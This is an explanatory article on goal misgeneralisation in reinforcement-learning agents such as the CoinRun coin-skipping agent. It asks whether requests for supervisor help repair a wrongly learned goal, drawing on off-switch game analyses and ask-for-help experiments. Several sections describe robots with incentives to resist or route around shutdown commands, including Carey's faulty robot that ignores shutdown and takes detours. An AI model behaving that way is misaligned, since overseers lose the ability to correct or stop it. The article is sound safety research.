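# Does asking for human help under uncertainty repair goals an agent has learned wrongly?

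## What is a learned proxy goal, and what would count as repairing it?

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure of machine learning in which an agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. This proxy goal called for nearly the same behaviour in training as the intended goal. Researchers first demonstrated the failure in 2022, in small video games and simulated worlds, and several groups have since looked for ways to prevent or contain it. One proposal is to have the agent ask a supervisor, either a human or a program, for help when it is uncertain or its surroundings are unfamiliar. Such help could do several different things for an agent with the wrong goal, and a higher score is evidence of only one of them.

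### How training produces a policy

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes its environment, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The designers write the rule that determines the reward. For example, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in small mazes where reaching a certain object gave a reward of +1, every other move gave −0.1, and each attempt ended after at most 200 moves.

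Training yields a policy: a learned rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. In most of the experiments that matter here the policy is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a game screen and puts out a probability for each available move. The training algorithm plays many episodes, checks which choices led to more reward than expected, and adjusts the network so that those choices become more probable. The quantity it tries to raise is the expected return,

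V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for a little less. Nothing in this procedure writes a goal into the network. Reward shapes the policy only through the situations that come up in training, and the "goal" of the finished agent is something an observer reads off its behaviour.

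Problems arise when those situations change. A distribution shift is a difference between training and deployment conditions, and an input unlike those seen in training is out-of-distribution. Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, gives two real-world examples. Networks trained to detect pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals, and a self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify someone crossing the street outside a crosswalk.

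### The coin and the wall

The standard demonstration, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), uses CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode. The trained agents looked successful, collecting the coin roughly 95% of the time by the end of training, according to Plaut.

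Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. It still played well, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

The agent's behaviour fit both "go to the wall" and "move right", so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It reached the wall in 114 episodes and kept going out the other side in all of them, which favours "move right". The agent's network has a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the policy during training. The critic's estimates peaked when the agent stood at the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different proxies, so the usual short description, that the agent learned to run to the wall, is slightly imprecise.

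It is also a little unclear whether the agent had learned to ignore the coin completely. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that the agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it only ever hit a displaced coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their agent missed the coin less often than a fully coin-blind one would have, so it may still have been weakly drawn to the coin.

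The same group ran a maze version in which the agent was a mouse and the reward was cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse navigated unfamiliar mazes to the upper right corner instead of going to the cheese.

### Telling a wrong goal from other failures

An agent can do badly after a distribution shift because its skills fail. In slides on the CoinRun work, Langosco and colleagues describe an agent that plays badly when the contrast of its images changes. Shah and colleagues turned another agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. Neither agent pursues a recognisable goal, whereas the CoinRun agent that jumps over the coin and clears the next three obstacles plainly does. Both groups regard goal misgeneralisation as the more dangerous failure because a competent agent can get far in pursuing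 a wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues turned the difference into a formal test, which compares two probabilities for the path τ that an agent follows through its environment. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing a reward function, averaged over many possible reward functions. The second, p_dev(τ), is the probability of the path if the agent is a "device", a rule that maps observations to actions with no goal behind it, averaged over many such devices. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ). They tried the test on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that led reliably to the place where the goal used to be were classed as goal-directed with probability 0.9999. For paths imitating a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random everywhere else,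 the probability of being goal-directed was 0.0674. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, as they acknowledge, so for CoinRun they rely on watching what the agent does.

Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that covers any learning system. In their sense, an agent has a goal if its behaviour looks like a good solution to some task, even if it has no inner representation of the goal or "desire" for it. To count as misgeneralising, the agent must also have the capabilities that the intended goal requires in the new setting, meaning that quick tuning would bring them out. If this definition is right, a modest amount of further training could correct any misgeneralising agent, but a supervisor's answers may not amount to that training.

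Goal misgeneralisation also differs from reward misspecification, or specification gaming, in which the reward itself is badly written. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems trained on people's ratings of their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, but no more accurate. The feedback itself favoured the wrong thing. CoinRun's reward did not have this flaw. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses, the agent received it if and only if it took the coin. An agent that exploits a flawed reward scores highly on that reward, while an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly even though the reward is correct. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes reward misspecification to an incorrect specification and goal misgeneralisation to an underspecified one. A single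 system can have both problems.

### Why the training data cannot settle which goal is meant

In the original CoinRun levels, a policy that heads for the coin and one that heads for the right-hand end make the same moves, touch the coin at the same moment and receive the same 10 points. The training algorithm uses only those points, so it has no basis for selecting one policy over the other.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define a level as non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. Such a level never provides a training signal against pursuing the proxy well. In a distinguishing situation, the two goals require different behaviour. The original CoinRun training contained no such situations, so a million more levels of the same kind would have given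 the agent more practice at jumping but no information about the coin.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a broader version. Suppose the training conditions are ambiguous between the intended objective and a second one that leads to very poor results elsewhere, and the training method may return any agent that performs optimally in training. Then the method may return an agent that optimises the second objective under new conditions. The proof shows that this outcome is possible but gives no probability for it. Shah and colleagues explain that which of the fitting policies emerges depends on inductive biases, the built-in leanings of a network and its training algorithm towards some solutions over others, and on accidents such as the network's random starting values. In CoinRun, those biases seem to have favoured travelling in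 one direction over seeking the small yellow coin.

An agent can learn a proxy goal even if some training levels distinguish it from the intended goal. If returns run from 0 to 1 and a fraction α of the training levels do this, a policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average shortfall is at most α. Real training stops near the optimum, say within ε of it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training can therefore stop at the proxy policy if α is no larger than ε. Consistent with this, the mouse still used location as a guide when Langosco and colleagues scattered the cheese over a small region around the corner.

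A toy example from Shah and colleagues has the same structure but doesn't involve a game. An assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. It scores each flight as a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes expense, stops and night flights. In one recorded choice, she took a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4. Her true weights score these flights −10 and −12. But the weights 1, −5 and 2 also put her choice first, by 9 to 1, and they reproduce all her other recorded choices too. When an assistant with those weights has to pick between two non-stop flights, it wrongly favors higher cost and flying at night.

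An agent mostly chooses consistently even where its training left the goal open. Brown and Young trained 108 maze agents, each on one goal object or on two in succession, and then offered them pairs of objects, a choice they had never faced in training. For each agent, they fitted a single score per object, like a chess rating. In 89.73% of the pairs held back from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. This consistency is a problem for any remedy that waits for the agent to be unsure, and it arose even though the training objective did not require it.

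### The proposal to ask

If the training data don't settle what the goal is, the agent needs information from another source. Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and now finds a vase there. Nothing the robot has seen shows whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. Broader training would help, but no designer can cover every situation in advance, and the world changes after training ends. Having a human watch every action would be too slow and too expensive. Plaut therefore argues for supervision that the agent requests.

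Shah and colleagues had already sketched an ideal version in 2022, in which the agent keeps every policy that fits the training data, rather than just one, and defers to humans wherever the policies disagree. In CoinRun, a policy that seeks the coin and a policy that runs right would agree throughout training and first disagree when a coin appeared in the middle of a level, which is when one would want the agent to ask. Shah and colleagues saw difficulties beyond the amount of computation required. An agent that needs unanimity may ask far too often, and one that averages over its candidate policies depends heavily on their initial weights.

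The first experiments used a simpler setup. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, took an ordinary CoinRun agent, the novice, and trained a second agent, the supervisor, on levels with the coin in random places. At every step, a program computed an uncertainty signal, such as the probability of the novice's most probable action. When the signal crossed a threshold, the supervisor supplied the action for that step. The ask-for-help percentage is the share of steps on which this happened. Help raised the novice's score, but whether that counts as repair depends on the kind of improvement.

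### Exposure, correction and repair

Exposure reveals that the agent has the wrong goal. In CoinRun, this happens when someone puts the coin halfway along a level and watches the agent jump over it. A request for help can also expose the goal if it comes near the coin and the supervisor's answer differs from the move the agent was about to make. A request in front of a difficult gap would not expose it. Exposure also doesn't change the agent. Shah and colleagues point out that after detecting a misgeneralised goal, the designers still have to work out how to change or retrain the model.

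Correction makes the agent behave correctly while it is being helped. For example, suppose the novice is about to leap over the coin, but the supervisor's action makes it land on the coin instead, and it receives a reward of 10. On the next level, without help, the novice runs to the wall. Correction can happen without exposure, because a supervisor who steps in at arbitrary moments may steer the agent to the coin without anyone noticing that it was heading somewhere else.

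Repair changes the agent so that it later behaves correctly without help. In CoinRun, this would mean using the supervisor's answers to update the novice's policy, switching the help off, and finding that the novice goes to the coin on new levels where the coin is in new places.

A higher score with help is evidence only of correction, not of repair. In the experiment by Trinh and colleagues, the supervisor's action replaced the novice's but did not change its policy, and they left learning from the supervisor's answers to future work. Repair was therefore impossible, whatever the scores were. If the threshold were set so that the novice asked at every step, the pair would score exactly what the supervisor scores alone, yet the novice's network would be identical to the one that ran past the coin. Because a score with help measures the novice and supervisor together, measuring repair requires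 testing the novice alone, before and after it receives help, in distinguishing situations.

Even that test has a limit, because an observer still has to infer the goal from behaviour. "Move right" and "go to the wall" looked the same until someone built a wall the agent could walk through, and a retrained agent's behaviour can be ambiguous in the same way. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. A novice whose supervisor taught it to fetch coins may likewise have learned to fetch yellow things, and levels where the coin is the only yellow object would not show the difference.

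## When does uncertainty give an agent a reason to ask?

Asking for help takes up the supervisor's time and makes the agent wait for an answer. Whether asking is worth the time and delay depends on how likely the agent is to go wrong on its own.

Imagine a CoinRun agent that, unlike the real one, keeps track of two candidate goals. It gives probability p to "reach the wall" and 1 − p to "reach the coin". The coin lies halfway along the level, so the agent has to choose. The right choice pays 10 and the wrong one pays nothing. An agent that acts alone picks the more probable goal and can expect 10 × max(p, 1 − p). If it asks a supervisor who knows the goal, it gets 10 for certain, less the cost of asking, c. Asking is therefore better when

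c < 10 × min(p, 1 − p).

At p = 0.5, the agent should ask if the penalty for asking is below 5. At p = 0.99, the penalty has to be below 0.1. At p = 1, the agent should never ask, however small the penalty is.

The p in this formula is the agent's own estimate, which may be badly wrong. If the designers wanted the coin and the agent has p = 1, it loses 10 on every such level but calculates that asking would gain it nothing. The value of asking also depends on the level. When the coin is next to the wall, both goals require the same moves, so an answer would change nothing even at p = 0.5. An agent that can remember the answer may benefit from it many times. At p = 0.99, one answer saves an expected 0.1 on each later level with a displaced coin, so over a hundred such levels, asking would be worthwhile for a penalty of up to 10.

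The supervisor in this example is never wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents built on language models, gives a more general rule that an agent should hand over a decision when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the loss from making the query. The agent should not always hand over the most uncertain cases, because the expert may be guessing too.

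### The Off-Switch Game

The best-known model of an agent with a reason to ask comes from research on whether robots will let people switch them off. A robot with a fixed objective has an incentive to prevent this, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which that incentive disappears.

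In their game, a robot is considering one action, which would give a human some utility U. The robot's aim is to maximise the human's utility, but only the human knows what U is. The robot has a probability distribution over its possible values. It moves first and has three options:

- Act at once, which yields U.
- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Defer, meaning that it proposes the action and waits. The human then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

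The switch can stand for any kind of veto. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the model fits any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a human.

Suppose first that the human never makes a mistake, and so allows the action when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Deferring then yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is max(U, 0). Without deferring, the robot can only compare the average value of acting with 0 and take the better one. Deferring is never worse:

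E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The proof is short. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so its average is at least as large as both averages. Deferring is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative. For example, let U be +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

| Robot's move | If U = +10 | If U = −10 | Expected value |
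|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring gains 4 over acting, all of it from the 0.4 chance of avoiding a loss of 10.

Greater confidence shrinks this gain but doesn't remove it. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. The assistant treats her utility from the booking as equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so it assigns a 90% probability to her liking the hotel. Booking outright has an expected utility of 40, and deferring to her has an expected utility of 40.5.

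The result holds only if the human's decisions depend on U and the robot is uncertain about U. If the switch went off at random, deferring could never beat the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot certain of U gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect human, and should not defer to one who might get this decision wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, in a model where the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

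### When the human makes mistakes

Now let the human give the wrong answer with probability e. In the example above, the robot gets its +10 only if the human correctly approves a good action, and it suffers the −10 if the human wrongly approves a bad one. Deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

At e = 0.1, asking yields 5, compared with 2 from acting. The two are equal at e = 0.4, and beyond that the robot does better by acting without asking. If asking also reduces the payoff by c, the robot should ask only when c is below 4 − 10e. Wängberg and colleagues derive the general version, which allows any belief about U and different error rates for good and bad actions.

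The break-even point of 0.4 is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. When gains and losses are the same size, the robot should defer only to a human who errs less often than it would. A robot that is 99% sure should therefore ignore a human with a 2% error rate, which is fine if its confidence is justified and a serious problem if not. If wrongly stopping loses more than wrongly going ahead, the robot should stop deferring at an even lower rate of human error. In Neth's hotel case, a wrongly cancelled booking loses 45 on average, while a wrongly approved one loses only 5. The assistant therefore stops deferring once Alice's answers mislead it more than about 1.2% of the time, even though it sees a 10% chance that she dislikes the hotel.

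People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To capture this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a human who approves the action with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more erratic choices. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the human's chance of approving rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human's choices track U closely. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what to do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so Δ is negative and the car shouldn't offer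 the toddler an off switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the effect of making the robot more unsure in a version of the game where it gets a noisy reading of the human's preferences. The human got the most value when the robot's uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

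Deferring is also different from learning, because an agent that defers has to follow the answer, while one that only learns from it can disregard it. Neth calculates that with an error rate of 2%, deferring to Alice is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because the assistant would book the hotel whatever she replied. So an agent may ask for help, receive a correct answer and still do what it would have done without asking.

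### Different knowledge, repeated decisions and costly answers

Even a perfectly rational human may not be the right one to decide if the agent knows something the human does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that is about to run code to delete files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. Running 2.0 code on a 1.0 system crashes the computer and scores −5, while running 1.0 code on a 2.0 system fails harmlessly and scores −1. Code that matches the system scores 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. If all four combinations are equally likely and the assistant always waits for approval, the best average score the pair can get is 1. They average 1.75 if the assistant runs 1.0 code without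 asking and defers only when the code is for 2.0. Giving the human more information does not reliably fix this, because in some of these games the assistant then defers less under the best policy.

A request can also be pointless because the human would not act on it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf will collapse if it grabs an item quickly. Going ahead would result in a loss of 840. The operator can't see the damage and thinks there is a 70% chance that the grab is safe and worth 430. By her estimate it is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would allow it. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and the robot doesn't ask because it expects no intervention. If the operator understood a request as a sign of danger, she would stop the grab. The robot should then ask whenever it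 thinks the chance that she has these preferences is above 100/840, or about 12%.

The original game lasts one round, and asking places no burden on the human. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes both assumptions. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider family of models in which an agent tries to serve a human whose preferences it has to discover. Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Suppose that in a game of 100 rounds, the robot proposes a harmful action and the human tells it to shut down. The robot now knows that this action is bad, but there may be a better one, so it stays on and proposes something else. Adding a "wait" reply removes this problem, because the human can then reject an action without ending the game. The burden of asking is harder to remove. Someone with a household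 robot would not want it to ask before picking up each mug, and a robot that takes the demands on their attention into account will sometimes act on a guess.

### Being unsure of the goal and being unsure of the next move

All these calculations require the agent to assign a probability to each possible goal, or at least to each value its action might have. An ordinary trained policy assigns probabilities only to actions, and it can give an action high probability even when the goal it has learned is wrong.

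Suppose the CoinRun novice comes to a coin in the middle of a level and gives a probability of 0.98 to jumping over it. This number reflects how strongly training fixed the response to such scenes, not the probability that the designers wanted the agent to reach the wall. An agent that was evenly split between the two goals, and chose its move accordingly, would give about 0.5 to jumping over the coin and 0.5 to landing on it. A policy can also be unsure of its move when the goal is not in doubt. In a maze with two equally short routes to the cheese, it may give 0.5 to each turn, but asking would not help because both turns are right.

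Plaut wants the agent to recognise that the training levels are ambiguous between coin and wall, but the finished network may not represent that ambiguity. Ordinary training does little to encourage this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot learn more about its reward behaves exactly the same if its range of possible reward functions is replaced with their average. Distinguishing the alternatives helps only when the agent has some way to find out which is right, such as asking a supervisor, and the novice had no such way in training.

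A policy may still spread its probabilities more evenly across moves in unfamiliar scenes, so uncertainty about the move could serve as a rough substitute for uncertainty about the goal. Experiments testing this have had mixed results.

The alternative is to build uncertainty about the goal into the agent. Plaut proposes this in reply to the objection that a misaligned agent would hide its uncertainty and avoid asking. He accepts that it probably would, but he intends requests for help to be part of the agent's training, not a way to catch a misaligned agent afterwards. An agent designed to be uncertain about its true objective has an incentive to ask, because the answer helps it learn that objective. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) makes the same distinction between an agent that treats its objective as settled, for which human oversight is only a risk to manage, and one that is truly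 uncertain, which can prefer to defer. There is dispute over how many trained systems treat their objectives as settled. The theorem about deferring does not apply to the CoinRun novice, because it was not built to be uncertain.

### When the agent is uncertain about the wrong things

An agent with explicit uncertainty may still leave the true goal out of the possibilities it considers, an error in its model called misspecification. Suppose the agent's only candidates are "reach the wall" and "keep moving right". Even if it considers them equally likely, both imply jumping over the coin, so it has no reason to ask there. If the supervisor steers it to the coin, the agent can only attribute this to human error, because a goal that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero under Bayes' rule, whatever the evidence.

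*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a worked example of this objection. A robot can take a cautious option worth 1 or a risky option worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. The robot knows these odds and tries to infer θ from the human's orders. But in 10% of cases, a programming error has flipped a sign, and the robot calculates the value of the risky option as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky option whatever it learns about θ and whatever the human tells it to do.

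In the 5% of games where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50. This lowers the game's average value by 2.5, which the good outcomes can't offset because none is worth more than 2. Giving the human a shutdown command partway through doesn't help, because a robot that expects 54 has no incentive to obey. The robot is correctly uncertain about θ, but its formula is wrong and it never doubts it. Carey explains that the earlier theorems don't cover this case because they assume that the robot's beliefs about the human's reward are correct.

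Carey also tried some repairs. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command, the human can secure an average of 0.9. But if there is a path around the point where the command takes effect, the faulty robot takes it. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when it is working properly. Compensating the robot for exactly what it would lose by shutting down works if the detour slightly reduces its reward, but fails if the detour increases its reward even trivially.

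Neth reaches a related conclusion without assuming a programming error. The Off-Switch Game was appealing because the robot would defer even if designers had not written down human preferences correctly. But once human answers can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its prior, the probabilities it starts with. A good prior over human preferences is presumably just as hard to write down as the preferences themselves.

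One reply is that this is too much to require. In a comment on his post with Freedman, Gleave notes that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, and that to his knowledge the CIRL researchers never believed their work solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also listed misspecification as future work. The reply is fair to them, but it does little to help a designer who cannot tell whether the agent's model contains such an error.

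A more practical reply is to have the agent consider a wider range of possibilities. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated robots that inferred a human's preferences from a series of orders. The preferences depended on ten features of each action. Robots whose models lacked some of these features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features were more obedient than those with the correct model, and still ended up doing better than one that followed every order. It is therefore better to include too many features than too few. Carey answers that no one can compute over all possible worlds and values, so any real system will use shortcuts, which can bring the errors back.

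Milli and colleagues also proposed a way for the robot to detect that its model is wrong. The robot obeys every order for an initial period and checks how often its own inferences would have led it to the same action. If the match is poor, it keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the unchecked one when features were missing, and just as well when none were. Carey showed that this check can fail too. A robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same could predict the human's choices perfectly throughout the trial, pass the check, and then perform the bad action every time.

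Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model serves an imperfect human better by sometimes disobeying. But a robot with a wrong model will disobey for what look like the same reasons. Gleave acknowledges that learning can make this worse, because an agent that has learned all it can may have no uncertainty left. If it has wrongly concluded that someone loves vanilla ice cream, it will not revise that conclusion when the person asks for chocolate.

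Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is full of errors. The CoinRun experiment by Trinh and colleagues is somewhat similar, since a separate program brings in the supervisor and the novice cannot refuse. But signals such as the probability of the top move come from the novice's own network, so a program that relies on them won't bring in the supervisor if the network is confident about jumping over the coin.

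## How did agents that ask for help do in CoinRun?

In 2024, Trinh and colleagues made the first direct test of whether a novice becomes less confident when it meets a misplaced coin. To their knowledge, no one had studied requests for help in an agent with a misgeneralised goal before. The novice collected more coins with help than without it, whichever uncertainty signal triggered the requests, but it did at least as well when it asked at random moments. The supervisor's moves clearly helped, but it is much less clear that using the signals to time the requests added anything.

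### Two agents and a thousand levels

Trinh and colleagues trained the novice and the supervisor with the same standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation). They used a second agent as the supervisor because having a person on call for every step of every level would have been slow. The supervisor had trained on levels with the coin in random places, like the test levels, so it had the experience that the novice lacked. It played well but not perfectly, since some helpers trained directly on the test levels later outscored it.

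The novice then played 1,000 test levels, each generated from a different random seed. Each time the novice asked for help, the supervisor made one move and immediately handed back control. The agent earned 10 points for getting the coin and none for anything else, so an average reward of 8 means it got the coin in 80% of levels.

Requests for help carried no penalty in this experiment. Because the value of a supervisor's time depends on the application, the researchers plotted average reward against the ask-for-help percentage and left readers to judge the trade-off. Varying the threshold produces a curve for each signal. All the curves have the same endpoints, because the novice plays alone at 0% and the supervisor plays alone at 100%. Signals can therefore differ only between those endpoints, where a better signal leads to more coins at the same percentage.

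Some of the differences between curves are small, and gaps of a tenth of a point could easily be due to chance. With rewards of 10 or 0 and a success rate of about 80%, the average over 1,000 levels has a standard error of about 0.13. The experiment also used only one novice and one supervisor, as far as the paper describes it, so averaging over many levels reduces the effect of variation between levels but not between training runs.

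### Five signals from the novice's choice of move

The novice's network produces a number for each available move, known as its logit. A formula called the softmax turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The novice then draws its move at random according to these probabilities. Trinh and colleagues expected that an agent in an unfamiliar situation would be unsure what to do and would spread its probability over several moves. They tried five ways of measuring this uncertainty. The table shows all five for two invented scenes, each with four possible moves. The logits are 4, 1, 0 and 0 in scene A, and 1, 1, 0 and 0 in scene B.

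| Signal | The novice asks when it is | Scene A | Scene B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | low | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Maximum logit | low | 4 | 1 |
| Probability of the move drawn | low | usually 0.92 | 0.37 or 0.13 |
| Logit of the move drawn | low | usually 4 | 1 or 0 |
| Entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | high | 0.36 | 1.28 |

All five signals separate these two scenes, but they are not equivalent. Subtracting 3 from every logit in scene A leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the maximum logit from 4 to 1, so the maximum logit also reflects how strongly the network responds to the scene overall. The two signals based on the move drawn depend partly on chance. In scene A, the novice picks one of its less probable moves about 8% of the time, and the signal then drops to 0.05 or lower even though the scene is familiar.

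None of these numbers has a natural cut-off, so Trinh and colleagues used the training levels to set the thresholds. They ran the novice on those levels, recorded the values at every step, and computed percentiles. With the threshold at the 20th percentile of maximum probability, for example, the novice asks for help whenever its top probability is lower than it was on 80% of training steps. This method needs no knowledge of the test levels, which designers will rarely have.

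On the training levels, the 20th percentile would by construction trigger requests on 20% of steps. On the test levels, each percentile also gave an ask-for-help percentage very close to its own value. If the moved coin had made the novice generally less confident, the same thresholds should have triggered many more requests. Over whole runs, then, the novice was about as confident with the coin moved as it had been in training. Its confidence may still have dropped sharply at particular moments, but the total number of requests gave no warning that anything had changed.

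### An anomaly detector

The other approach ignores the novice's choice of move and looks at whether the scene itself is unusual. For this, Trinh and colleagues used Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), an anomaly detector that Ruff and colleagues introduced in 2018. It is a separate neural network, f, that converts each input x into a point in an abstract space. Training adjusts the network so that the points for normal inputs lie as close as possible to a fixed centre c, inside the tightest sphere that will hold them. The anomaly score of a new input is its distance from that centre,

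s(x) = ‖f(x) − c‖,

and the novice asks for help when the score is above a threshold.

The detector was trained on observations from the novice's own runs on the training levels and needs no examples of anomalies. The thresholds were again percentiles of the scores from training. For this detector, a higher percentile means fewer requests for help, because more scenes count as normal. The trained network is small and fast enough to score every step of a game.

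Trinh and colleagues built two versions. One took the raw image of the game screen as input, and the other took the novice's internal features, which are the numbers in the second-to-last layer of its network, from which the logits are computed. They hoped a coin in the middle of a level, which never occurred in training, would get a high score as soon as it came into view.

### The first results

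The novice scored higher with any of the five signals based on the choice of move than it did alone, even when it asked for help very rarely. There was no significant difference between the five. Trinh and colleagues conclude from this that asking for help can mitigate goal misgeneralisation.

Trinh and colleagues then watched the runs to see when the novice asked for help. It asked most often at the far right wall, where the coin had been in training, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level, so it had usually passed the coin by the time it asked. They suggest that the agent realises at the wall that there is no coin and that the level isn't ending with a reward as expected. A simpler explanation is that the novice had little training in which move to make there, whether or not it notices that the coin is missing. Touching the coin ended the level in training, so the novice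 hardly ever stood at the wall with no coin left to reach.

Late requests are a poor safety measure, as the researchers say, because the purpose of asking is to get advice before a mistake. But they can help expose the wrong goal. In a log of where the novice asked, requests would cluster at the right-hand end of levels where the coin was somewhere else, which is a strong hint about where the novice had been heading.

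The anomaly detector clearly beat the signals based on the choice of move when it used the novice's internal features as input, but barely beat them when it used raw images. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin fills too few pixels to stand out against the background pattern, the colours of the ground and the monsters.

The comparison with random requests casts doubt on whether the higher-scoring signals caught more of the novice's errors. Asking with a fixed probability at every step clearly outscored all five signals based on the choice of move, and did about as well as the detector that used the novice's internal features. That detector also led the novice to ask throughout the level rather than mainly at the end, but Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

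Beating the unaided novice was an easy test, because the score should rise when a better player makes a fifth of the moves, even if those moves are chosen arbitrarily. The version that asks at random has the same supervisor and makes the same number of requests, so any gain over it would have to come from asking at the right moments. None of the signals clearly beat the random version, and five did worse.

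The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, announced the study by Trinh and colleagues by saying that the answer is "mostly yes", although current methods have "substantial weaknesses". "Mostly yes" is a fair answer to whether a supervisor's help raises the score. But the comparison with asking at random suggests that the novice's uncertainty does not show when help is needed, at least for these signals and this kind of help.

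### Why the timing mattered when help lasted one step

Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests worked because some came at the beginning and in the middle of a level, before the novice had made its mistake. A rough calculation supports this. Langosco and colleagues describe a typical test episode in which their agent reached the end wall at about step 35. Suppose the novice takes as long, misses the coin on the way, and stays at the wall until step 1,000. If it asks for help at random on 20% of steps, the supervisor makes about 7 of the first 35 moves. If it asks on 20% of steps but only at the wall, it makes 200 requests, all after it has passed the coin.

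The same request also helps less at the wall. Before the novice passes the coin, it is already heading roughly the right way, and one or two different moves may be enough to make it land on the coin instead of jumping over it. Once it is at the wall, it has to walk a long way back to the left. A supervisor who controls a single step can only start that walk, because the novice heads right again as soon as it regains control.

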